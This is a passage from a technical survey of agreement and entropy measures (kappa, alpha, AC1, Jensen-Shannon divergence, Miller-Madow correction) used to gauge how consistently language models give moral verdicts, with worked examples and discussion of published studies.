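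Wei and colleagues found that kappa was typically negative for option order, and they interpret this as strong sensitivity to order. A value near −1 would support that interpretation, because it means that reversing the options nearly always changes the answer. A value slightly below zero is ambiguous, because a question with almost constant answers also produces one. For moral verdicts, the base rates should come from the whole set of dilemmas. The pairwise flip rate can provide a figure for each dilemma.

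### Kappa as a ratio of variances

With two possible verdicts, kappa has a simple interpretation that makes clear what the correction for chance does. Suppose that a model answers "permissible" to dilemma $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, independently on each repeat. Two repeats then differ with probability $2\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. Let $p$ be the average of $\pi_i$ over all dilemmas, which is the base rate in a large sample. Two answers drawn from the whole table differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the average within-dilemma figure to the whole-table figure:

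$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\overline{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\overline{\pi_i^2}-p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi_i)}{p(1-p)},$$

where the bar denotes an average over dilemmas. The numerator is the variance of the verdict probabilities, in other words how much the model's tendency to say "permissible" differs from one dilemma to another. The denominator is the largest variance that the base rate allows, which a model reaches if it answers every dilemma with complete certainty one way or the other. The same result holds with more than two verdicts if one adds up the variances for all the verdicts and divides by the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$.

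A finite table contains only the observed shares, and chance adds to their spread. The variance ratios of the observed shares for Models B, C and D are 0.90, 0.64 and 0.60, all somewhat above their kappas of 0.889, 0.600 and 0.556. Kappa removes this excess by comparing pairs of separate answers, and the variance ratio and kappa converge as the number of repeats grows.

Alpha has the same structure. Artstein and Poesio derive it from the analysis of variance, a standard method that separates variation within groups from variation in the whole dataset. With "permissible" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the squared deviations sum to 2.5 in each of Model B's ten split dilemmas and to zero in the others. Dividing the total of 25 by 900 (1,000 answers minus the 100 estimated averages) gives a within-dilemma variance of 0.0278. The variance of all the answers is 250/999, or 0.2503. Alpha is one minus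 the ratio of the within-dilemma variance to the overall variance. That ratio is 11.1%, so alpha is 0.889.

Kappa and alpha therefore measure how well a model's verdicts distinguish between dilemmas. Stability contributes to this but is not enough. Krippendorff says alpha is zero when observers cannot tell the units apart. A model that gives every dilemma the same mixture of answers meets this condition, even if it rarely departs from its usual verdict.

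The earlier model, which gives its less common verdict 10% of the time on every dilemma, has an expected pairwise flip rate of 18%. If half the dilemmas lean towards "permissible" and half towards "wrong", its long-run kappa is 0.64. If nine in ten lean towards "permissible", kappa falls to 0.39, and if all of them do, it is 0. The model is equally noisy each time, and only the selection of dilemmas has changed. The drop in kappa would therefore mislead a reader who wants to know how often a chatbot will contradict itself. It is useful for judging whether the verdicts carry information about the dilemma, because verdicts that lean the same way on every dilemma carry very little.

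### Brennan-Prediger and AC1

Two other coefficients keep the common formula but replace the expected agreement. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient sets it to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of categories (here, possible verdicts), as Bennett and colleagues had done. Brennan and Prediger argued in 1981 that an even distribution is the best model of chance for someone with no independent knowledge of how common each category is. Artstein and Poesio reply that a researcher can estimate the distribution from the data afterwards. They also repeat Scott's objection that adding unused categories raises the score. For example, if observed agreement is 80%, the coefficient is 0.60 with two categories and 0.75 after three unused ones are added.

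Gwet's AC1 uses

$$P_e=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

In *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, Moons and Vandervieren (2023) summarise Gwet's complaint that kappa's chance term treats all the ratings as though raters had assigned them at random. Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only some of the time and that their guesses are spread evenly over the options. It estimates the share of guesses from the base rates, and the more uneven these are, the lower the estimate. This inference is doubtful for a language model, because a program that always prints "permissible" has very uneven base rates without having judged anything.

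The expected agreement for Models B, C and D is 50% under all three methods, so each model's score is the same under all three. For Model A, the expected agreement is 98.02% under Fleiss' kappa, 50% under Brennan-Prediger and 1.98% under AC1. When base rates are uneven, the sum of their squares is always above $1/k$, and AC1's formula always gives a value below it. Fleiss' kappa is therefore the lowest of the three scores and AC1 the highest, unless agreement is perfect or the base rates are even.

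### Kappa for paraphrased trolley problems

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply kappa to a model's repeated moral verdicts. Its dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The main study put such dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. To test whether wording affected the results, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and gave them to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages, from English to Uyghur. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling should have added little variation.

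At least four of the five answers matched for 75.9% of the prompts. Across pairs of paraphrases, 81% of the answers matched and the average Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. Jin and colleagues describe the outputs as relatively consistent and add that the larger of the two models was more consistent.

If each answer named one of the two groups, the first two figures imply that all five answers matched on about 65% of the dilemmas, so at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on about 35%. Agreement of 81% and an average kappa of 0.56 imply an expected agreement of about 57%, which would arise if one verdict made up roughly two thirds of the answers. This estimate is rough because an average of many kappas needn't equal the kappa of the averages. For studies with more than two coders, Artstein and Poesio advise against averaging over pairs and recommend a single coefficient, which would be simple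 to compute for five paraphrases.

### Alpha for repeated runs of a model judge

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used alpha to test models that grade other models' writing. Three open models each graded the same material three times, with the same prompt and settings. One task, from the SummaC benchmark, was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with an article. The other, from MT-Bench, was to choose the better of two conversations or declare a tie, which the researchers treated as lying between the two choices.

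| Model judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the conversations, even Qwen gave three identical judgments in only 61.3% of cases. The researchers also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on alpha. This is expected because alpha, like the pairwise flip rate, compares answers in pairs.

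The paper's formula for expected disagreement omits the correction for self-matches. With two equally distant labels, as in the summary task, the resulting coefficient is Fleiss' kappa, though the paper calls it something else. Three runs over 5,212 summaries produce more than 15,000 answers, so the omission changes the coefficient far too little to affect the table.

A larger problem is that readers can't tell from alpha alone how often the judges changed their answers. Llama's alpha of 0.33 on the summaries would mean that 34% of its pairs of answers differed if it used the two labels equally often, but only 12% if it used one of them 90% of the time. The ranking of the three judges could also reflect differences in their base rates as well as in their consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier choose alpha over simpler measures because it corrects for chance agreement, which is a good reason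 to report it, but readers also need the observed agreement and the base rates to interpret it.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called negative kappa values poor, values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Jin and colleagues cite this scale's thresholds for moderate and substantial agreement. Wei and colleagues use the same labels and say that a robust system should ideally be "almost perfect", or above 0.8.

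Landis and Koch called these boundaries "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists sorted patient records into four categories by how certain they were that the patient had multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of 149 records from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans. Cohen's kappa for the published counts is about 0.21 and 0.30, so both results count as "fair" on this scale.

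Other authors have drawn up different scales. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets Landis and Koch's labels beside Altman's version, which changes "substantial" to "good" and "slight" to "poor". Researchers who label texts mostly follow a stricter convention from Krippendorff's 1980 work, which treats values above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as a basis for tentative conclusions. Haldar and Hockenmaier measure their judges against the 0.8 threshold. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". They compare deciding how much agreement is enough to a black art.

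None of these scales was designed for repeated answers from one model, and there is little reason to expect them to work for that purpose. A threshold for human coders reflects how much two people can reasonably differ over the same instructions. One might require much higher agreement when a model receives the same question twice, and perhaps lower agreement when the question is rephrased and asked in Uyghur.

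The labels also depend on the choice of coefficient and dilemmas, not just on the model's stability. Jin and colleagues' kappa of 0.56 is moderate, but the Brennan-Prediger coefficient for 81% agreement between two options is 0.62, which is substantial. A model that gives its less common verdict 10% of the time on each dilemma has substantial agreement on a balanced set, but only fair agreement when nine in ten dilemmas lean the same way.

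## Entropy and divergence between answer distributions

Flip rates and agreement coefficients compare answers with one another. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a single answer. In information theory, an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise: none if it always happens, one bit if it happens half the time, and more as it gets rarer. The item entropy of a dilemma is the average surprise of the answers in its row of the verdict table:

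$$H_i=-\sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{n}.$$

A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. A unanimous row has an entropy of 0 bits, and a 5 to 5 split has 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. In a 9 to 1 split, the minority answer has 3.32 bits and each of the other nine has 0.15, for an average of 0.469. Over all 100 dilemmas, the mean item entropy is 0.047 bits for Model A, 0.100 for B, 0.469 for C and 0.400 for D.

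With $k$ possible verdicts, entropy can't exceed $\log_2 k$ bits, which it reaches when all verdicts are equally common. Normalized entropy is entropy divided by this maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1, but its value depends on how many options the researcher offers. GPT-4o's answers to Himmelreich's original trolley prompt fell into four categories and had an entropy of 1.81 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.91 after normalization.

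### The weight of rare dissent

Entropy is more sensitive to an occasional odd answer than the pairwise flip rate or the minority share. The table gives each score for ten answers as a percentage of its value for an even split.

| Split | Item entropy | Pairwise flip rate | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 72% | 64% | 40% |
| 7 to 3 | 88% | 84% | 60% |
| 5 to 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

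A rare verdict is more surprising, which partly offsets its low weight in the entropy calculation. This is useful for detecting occasional contradictory answers, but a drawback if the odd answer is really a sorting error, because one misread reply in ten raises a row's entropy from 0 to 0.469 bits.

A formula in Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008), in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, connects these scores. It defines a family of measures known as Tsallis entropies:

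$$S_q=\frac{1-\sum_j p_j^{\,q}}{q-1}.$$

At $q=2$ this is $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, the pairwise flip rate over a long run of answers. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes Shannon entropy, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes the number of verdicts that occur, minus one. With two possible verdicts, that is 1 for a split dilemma and 0 for a unanimous one, so its average over dilemmas is the any-flip rate. Shannon entropy therefore gives rare dissent more weight than the pairwise flip rate does, but less than the any-flip rate does. Like the any-flip rate, it ranks Model C behind Model D.

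### Does entropy predict which dilemmas are fragile?

Item entropy is calculated separately for each dilemma, so researchers can use it to look for dilemmas on which rewording will change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 200 of their Reddit posts, asking each model for 15 answers per post. They computed entropy from 14 answers and counted flips against the remaining one, so that no answer could influence both measures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. In their fitted curves, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% for posts with a normalized entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% for posts at 0.4.

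Much of this relation would appear even if nobody rewrote the posts. With five options, a normalized entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a two-way split of about 66 to 34, and two answers drawn from that split differ 45% of the time. Noise alone could therefore account for most of the flips on these posts. At a normalized entropy of 0.05, the same calculation gives only about 3%, far below the observed 15% to 25%. High entropy therefore identifies posts whose verdicts will often change, but these figures don't show that rewording has a larger effect on them.

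### Separating noise from sensitivity to wording

When a study asks each question in several forms, the answers can vary within a form or between forms. Scherrer and colleagues introduced measures for distinguishing these two kinds of variation in moral surveys. For one scenario, let $p_f$ be the distribution of verdicts under question form $f$, let $F$ be the number of forms, and let $\bar p$ be the mean of the $F$ distributions.

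| Quantity | Name in the paper | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Within-form entropy | Average question-form-specific action entropy (QF-E) | $\frac{1}{F}\sum_f H(p_f)$ |
| Pooled entropy | Marginal action entropy | $H(\bar p)$ |
| Question-form consistency | QF-C | $1-\frac{1}{F}\sum_f D(p_f\,\Vert\,\bar p)$ |

Here $D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log_2(p_j/q_j)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise for someone who expects the distribution $q$ when the answers follow $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of these divergences from the mean distribution. It is zero if every form produces the same distribution, and with two verdicts it can't exceed 1 bit.

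Pooled entropy is exactly the sum of within-form entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Because $\bar p$ is the mean of the separate distributions, the pooled entropy is

$$H(\bar p)=-\frac{1}{F}\sum_f\sum_j p_{fj}\log_2\bar p_j.$$

The logarithm splits into two parts, $-\log_2\bar p_j=-\log_2 p_{fj}+\log_2(p_{fj}/\bar p_j)$. Substituting this gives each form's own entropy plus its divergence from the mean:

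$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_f H(p_f)+\frac{1}{F}\sum_f D(p_f\,\Vert\,\bar p).$$

Martins and colleagues give the identity for any set of weights. They also point out that the divergence equals the mutual information between form and verdict, which is the number of bits by which knowing the form reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

Two of Himmelreich's trolley prompts illustrate the sum. The answers had an entropy of 1.81 bits when the prompt only named the problem and 0 bits when it described the problem in full, because all 100 answers to the full description were yes. The average within-form entropy is 0.91 bits. Pooling the two sets of answers gives an entropy of 1.60 bits, so the divergence is 0.69 bits. Some of that divergence may be reasonable, since the longer prompt supplies facts that the model has to recall when given the shorter one.

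The weights matter because they represent how often people use each wording. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six forms equally but left the choice to the analyst, since nobody has a good model of how users phrase such questions. If a model always answers "permissible" under some wordings and "wrong" under the others, its pooled entropy is 1 bit when people use the two groups equally often, but 0.469 bits when they use one group nine times out of ten.

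### A coin-tosser and a wording-led judge

Two hypothetical judges answer each dilemma repeatedly under six wordings. The coin-tosser picks "permissible" or "wrong" at random every time. The wording-led judge always says "permissible" under three of the wordings and "wrong" under the other three.

| Judge | Within-form entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Pooled entropy | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
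| Coin-tosser | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| Wording-led judge | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Pooled entropy can't distinguish the judges. A flip rate computed across wordings separates them only slightly, since two answers to different wordings disagree 50% of the time for the coin-tosser and 60% of the time for the wording-led judge. Yet the practical difference is large. Anyone who asks the coin-tosser the same question a few times will notice that it has no settled view. The wording-led judge appears completely reliable to a person who always uses the same words, who will discover the problem only by comparing answers with someone who worded the question differently.

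Question-form consistency doesn't identify the better judge either, since it gives the coin-tosser a perfect score, so Scherrer and colleagues plot it together with within-form entropy. They consider models that are certain but inconsistent hard to interpret, because such models seem to hold specific beliefs that depend on the question's form.

Both types were among the 28 models in their survey. Six small models had unusually high pooled entropy on scenarios where one action was clearly preferable. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, resembled the wording-led judge, with low entropy within each form but low consistency between forms. When the researchers read the replies, they found that these models' verdicts changed with option order and question template. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models from the BigScience project,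 were closer to the coin-tosser, with similar uncertainty under every form.

The researchers set the threshold between consistent and inconsistent models at a QF-C of 0.6. This is fairly strict for a model that is always certain, because if its verdict reverses under just one of the six forms, the divergence on that scenario is 0.65 bits and QF-C is 0.35.

Researchers can't separate within-form entropy from divergence between forms at temperature zero, because within-form entropy is then zero or close to it. When Scherrer and colleagues ran six models at this setting, the pooled entropy equaled the divergence. Faghih and colleagues chose deterministic answers so that all the variation in their data would come from the paraphrases. With deterministic answers, however, a model with a 51% preference for "permissible" under every wording can't be distinguished from one with a 100% preference.

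### Entropy over top answers

Moore and colleagues object to the common shortcut of taking only the model's most likely answer to each question and computing the entropy of those answers. This treats two opposite answers the same whether the model is certain or uncertain of them.

A model that answers "permissible" 51% of the time under half of the wordings and 49% of the time under the rest has the same top answers as the wording-led judge, so the entropy of the top answers is 1 bit for both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses the full probabilities, is 0.0003 bits for this model and 1 bit for the wording-led judge. For this reason, Moore and colleagues computed a divergence from the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer options. They preferred the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and has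 an upper limit.

They also complain that entropy falls too slowly as agreement increases. When eight of nine top answers agree, it is still about half its maximum. Switching to the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence wouldn't fix this. When every distribution puts all its probability on one answer, the within-form entropy is zero, so the identity makes the divergence equal to the pooled entropy. Moore and colleagues used a variant that averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each distribution and a central one chosen to minimize that average. Their formula gives about 36% of the maximum when one answer in nine differs, so the variant falls faster than entropy, but not dramatically.

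Moore and colleagues report that the variant has a ceiling of about 0.46 for two labels and 0.56 for three. These ceilings match the square root of the formula's maximum in nats, whereas the formula itself has a maximum of 0.31 bits for two labels. Llama 3's score of about 0.4 on questions about euthanasia is therefore close to the ceiling, though it would be moderate on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting such a score from 1 doesn't make it comparable with QF-C.

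Using probabilities also creates a problem for comparisons with people. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models were at least as consistent as their 165 human participants. But the participants chose an answer, which the researchers had to treat as a probability of 0 or 1. A person who supports euthanasia in half of the paraphrases and opposes it in the rest gets the maximum score for inconsistency. A model that moves between 60% and 40% support changes its top answer just as often, but the standard divergence between its answers is only 0.03 bits.

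This difference favours any model that hedges. It may also partly explain their finding that base models (those not yet trained to be assistants) were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, the same reversals will produce a larger divergence. Reporting the entropy of the top answers alongside the divergence would help to show how much of the difference comes from hedging, and would allow people and models to be compared on equal terms.

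### Correcting entropy for base rates

Item entropy ignores base rates, as flip rates do. The identity for pooled entropy provides a correction if dilemmas take the place of wordings. The entropy of the base rates, $H(V)$, is then the sum of the mean item entropy, $\bar H$, and the mutual information between dilemma and verdict, $I(D;V)$. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the base rates gives the corrected score:

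$$U=\frac{I(D;V)}{H(V)}=\frac{H(V)-\bar H}{H(V)}.$$

This score is the share of the uncertainty about a verdict that disappears once we know which dilemma the model was judging. It is 1 if every dilemma has a fixed verdict and 0 if every dilemma gets the same mixture of verdicts. It is undefined for a program that always prints the same verdict, since there is no uncertainty to remove.

Replacing Shannon entropy with $1-\sum_j p_j^2$ in both places in the formula for $U$ gives the ratio of variances that kappa estimates. The two corrected scores therefore differ in the same way as entropy and the pairwise flip rate, with $U$ penalising rare dissent more heavily than kappa does.

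In a study with several wordings, the entropy of the base rates has three parts:

$$H(V)=\text{within-form entropy}+\text{divergence between wordings}+I(D;V),$$

where the first two terms are averages over dilemmas. They represent the two kinds of inconsistency, noise and sensitivity to wording. The third is the part of the variation that a moral judge ought to have, at least if the dilemmas call for different verdicts.

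| Model | Entropy of base rates | Mean item entropy | Mutual information | $U$ | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| C | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| D | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The value of $U$ for Model A looks wrong. It implies that the dilemma removes 42% of the uncertainty, yet the model's kappa is about zero. The cause is a bias that affects every entropy computed from a small number of answers.

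### Token probabilities and sampled answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the verdict is a single letter, a researcher with access to these probabilities can compute the entropy of the verdict without sampling. Moore and colleagues did this for their multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, the verdict's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every sentence that expresses it, which is impractical to calculate.

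Many companies also withhold the probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4 or Claude, so they sampled ten answers per question form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the others, and used the share of samples that gave each answer instead.

Sampled answers depend on the temperature setting. Scherrer and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model chooses between two single-token verdicts and one has an 80% probability at temperature 1, that probability rises to 97% at 0.4, and the entropy drops from 0.72 to 0.20 bits. Entropies from studies with different temperatures are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and dilemmas.

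### Why small samples make entropy too low

Entropy estimated from a small sample of answers tends to be too low, because small samples tend to look more lopsided than the distribution they come from and often miss a rare verdict altogether. Five tosses of a fair coin, for example, can't split evenly, and their observed entropy averages 0.83 bits, although the true value is 1. With ten tosses, the average is 0.92. The pairwise flip rate doesn't have this bias.

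McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this effect on language models' free-text answers, which they grouped by meaning. They used the entropy from 100 answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, as a stand-in for the true entropy. Estimates from ten answers, the usual number in such studies, were too low on average. The effect is smaller for verdicts chosen from a fixed list, because the researcher knows which categories exist.

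The best-known remedy is the Miller-Madow correction, which dates from 1955. In bits, it adds

$$\frac{m-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

to the entropy of a row, where $m$ is the number of different verdicts that occur among its $n$ answers. Strimmer includes it in the *entropy* package for the statistical language R, whose default unit is the nat.

With 15 answers per dilemma, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the correction adds 0.048 bits for each distinct verdict beyond the first. It raises the entropy of a 14 to 1 split from 0.353 to 0.401 bits. Dividing by $\log_2 5$, for the five options, gives normalized values of 0.152 before the correction and 0.173 after. The entropy of a unanimous set of answers stays at zero. An 8 to 7 split goes from 0.997 to 1.045 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two verdicts.

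Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's formula has no correction. Their mean normalized entropies were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. These scores reflect little disagreement among answers. GPT-4.1 would get its score if one answer differed from the others on about 28% of the posts and none did on the rest. If one answer differed on every post, the score would be slightly lower than DeepSeek's.

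The Miller-Madow correction removes only part of the bias when dissent is rare. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict 5% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.286 bits. Fifteen answers yield 0.232 bits on average, and the correction raises this to 0.258. Some bias remains because 46% of such samples are unanimous and receive no correction. The Chao-Shen estimator, an alternative that McCabe and colleagues tested, uses the number of categories seen exactly once to estimate how much the sample has missed. In this example it overshoots, averaging 0.32 bits. Paninski (2003) warns that with too little data, as here, entropy and information estimates can remain biased after correction, and standard confidence intervals greatly understate the error.

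The bias also makes noise look like sensitivity to wording. With five answers per form and six forms, the coin-tosser's within-form entropy averages 0.83 bits. The pooled entropy, from 30 answers, averages 0.98 bits, so the estimated divergence is about 0.14 bits instead of zero, and QF-C is 0.86 instead of 1. With ten answers per form, the false divergence falls to 0.06 bits. For uncertain models, Scherrer and colleagues' QF-C was therefore biased further downward on the clear-cut scenarios, where they took five answers per form, than on the ambiguous ones.

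Model A's mutual information is too high for the same reason. The entropy of its base rates comes from 1,000 answers and is nearly exact, but each item entropy comes from only ten answers and is too low. The Miller-Madow correction reduces $U$ only from 0.42 to 0.34. Shuffling works better. Redistributing Model A's 1,000 answers at random over the dilemmas makes the true mutual information zero and gives a mean item entropy of 0.046 bits. Using this figure in place of $H(V)$ gives a $U$ of −0.02, in line with kappa. The same procedure gives 0.89 for Model B, 0.49 for C and 0.57 for D.

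## Skewed base rates and the dispute over kappa

Model A changes its verdict less often than Model B, and its answers are easier to predict. But Fleiss' kappa is about zero for A and close to its maximum for B. The scores rank the models differently because 99% of A's answers are "permissible", while B uses both verdicts equally often.

| Score | Model A | Model B | More consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
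| Pairwise flip rate | 2.0% | 5.6% | A |
| Mean item entropy | 0.047 bits | 0.100 bits | A |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.01 | 0.89 | B |
| Corrected entropy, $U$ | 0.42 | 0.90 | B |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.96 | 0.89 | A |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | A |

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa goes wrong in cases like Model A's or correctly reports something that raw agreement misses.

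### The kappa paradox

With two verdicts, kappa depends only on the pairwise flip rate $d$ and the base rate $p$:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Kappa's denominator is the chance that two answers drawn from the full set of answers differ. It shrinks as one verdict becomes more dominant, so the same flip rate lowers kappa more. In the table below, the flip rate stays at 5% while the base rate changes.

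| Base rate of "permissible" | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.90 | almost perfect |
| 80% | 0.680 | 0.84 | almost perfect |
| 90% | 0.820 | 0.72 | substantial |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.47 | moderate |
| 97% | 0.942 | 0.14 | slight |

At a pairwise flip rate of 5%, kappa reaches zero when the base rate is 97.4%. The base rate can hardly go any higher, because that flip rate requires at least 2.5% of the responses to be the less common answer.

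Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this a paradox and added a second. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* (2014) describes both. First, kappa can be low when a condition is very common or very rare. Second, if two pairs of observers agree equally often, the pair with more similar base rates may get the lower kappa, because similar base rates raise the expected agreement. The second affects Cohen's kappa but not Fleiss' kappa, which pools the observers' base rates.

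*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4%, the same as Model B's, but the coefficient with pooled base rates is −0.029. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests. However, the raters said no only seven times between them, and never about the same person, so the data don't show that they can recognise someone without the trait.

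### How often a rare verdict is repeated

Suppose a model says that an action is wrong. How likely is another repeat of the same dilemma to give that verdict too? Every pair of differing answers contains exactly one "wrong", so if $q$ is the base rate of "wrong", the chance is

$$s=1-\frac{d}{2q}.$$

Specific agreement on "impermissible" is 94.4% for Model B and zero for Model A. In the example where the flip rate stays at 5%, it falls from 95% when the verdicts are balanced to 17% when 97% of the answers are "permissible".

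The formula for kappa is the same except that its denominator is $2q(1-q)$. When "wrong" is rare, $1-q$ is close to 1, so kappa is close to $s$ and is roughly the chance that a second answer confirms a rare verdict. Raw agreement mostly reflects how often the common verdict recurs. Someone whose chatbot has just given the rare verdict that they are about to do something wrong may care much more about kappa.

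Model A's ten "wrong" answers fall on ten different dilemmas, which gives the highest pairwise flip rate possible for a table with ten such answers in 1,000. If all ten had fallen on one dilemma, the flip rate would be zero and kappa would be 1. With these base rates, agreement can only vary between 98% and 100%, and Model A is at the minimum.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that if two raters each say yes in 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80% of the cases. Agreement of 80% would be respectable if the verdicts were balanced, but here it is the lowest possible.

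### Low coefficients in three published studies

To check their rewritten Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two reviewers' answers to the same yes-or-no questions about 100 of them, so the coefficients measure agreement between raters rather than between repeated answers. The reviewers agreed on 98 posts about whether the rewrite had changed the intended feature, but Cohen's kappa was 0.00 and alpha was −0.01. One reviewer said yes to all 100 posts and the other to 98, so the agreement expected by chance was also 98%.

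Two other questions in this audit show how unstable kappa becomes under skew. One asked whether the text was coherent, and the other whether the rewrite passed overall. On both, the first reviewer approved 99 posts and the second 95, but kappa was 0.32 for coherence and −0.02 for the overall pass. The difference comes from a single post, which both reviewers rejected as incoherent. On the overall pass, the two reviewers had no rejections in common.

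Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low coefficients to the kappa paradox. This explanation is less convincing for the question about unintended changes, where agreement was 75% and kappa was −0.04. One reviewer flagged 19 posts and the other 8, which means only one post was on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two, so the low kappa correctly indicates that the reviewers were not finding the same faults.

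In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) also compared raters, in this case three language models. The models judged chatbot answers about where German and Dutch parties stand on election issues. To assess impartiality, they checked five things, including whether the chatbot had praised a party's position or softened its rhetoric. They used another group of questions to check whether the answer was as certain as the evidence allowed.

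| Questions | Share of the more common verdict | Unanimous judgments | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.29 |
| Certainty | 64.1% | 92.5% | 0.89 |

The judges were unanimous almost equally often on both groups, so nearly all of the gap in kappa comes from the base rates. AC1 for impartiality is about 0.95. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same votes would count as "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

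Peters and colleagues report AC1 because they think kappa underestimates agreement when pass rates are high. But an impartiality benchmark is meant to find failures, and the published figures imply that when one judge reported a failure, another agreed only about 31% of the time, compared with 98% when one judge passed an answer. Most of the disagreement was over whether the chatbot had softened the party's rhetoric, a question on which the judges were unanimous 76% of the time.

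In the third study, *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026), three language models labelled 1,126 arguments by whether they worked by inference, analogy, contradiction, case analysis or none of these. Each model labelled every argument three times. The researchers computed alpha from all nine sets of labels together, so alpha doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from models changing their own labels between repeats.

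| Type of argument | Share with inference as the modal label | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 56.5% | 0.75 |
| Everyday | 93.9% | 0.58 |
| Legal | 83.5% | 0.55 |

Soares de Lima and colleagues warn against concluding that the models labelled everyday and legal arguments less reliably. They say raw agreement was highest for these types but don't publish the figures. Treating the modal labels as base rates gives a rough estimate of 95% agreement for everyday arguments, 87% for legal ones and 86% for mathematical ones. Skew is therefore a good explanation of the low alpha for everyday arguments. The estimate for legal arguments is barely higher than for mathematical ones, so it offers little support for their claim.

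### The case against kappa

Gwet objects that kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy does not, which is a serious fault if the coefficient is supposed to describe the raters. Suppose two raters each classify people correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the person has the trait, and make their errors independently. They will agree in 90.5% of cases however common the trait is, but kappa is 0.81 when half the people have the trait and 0.14 when 99% do.

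Gwet's remedy, AC1, treats agreement as due to chance only if at least one rater guesses. With two verdicts, a guess matches the other rater's answer half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is half the share of cases that involve a guess. Nobody can observe this share, so Gwet approximates it by $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when the verdicts are balanced and approaches 0 as either one approaches 100% of the verdicts. Halving it gives AC1's expected agreement, $2p(1-p)$.

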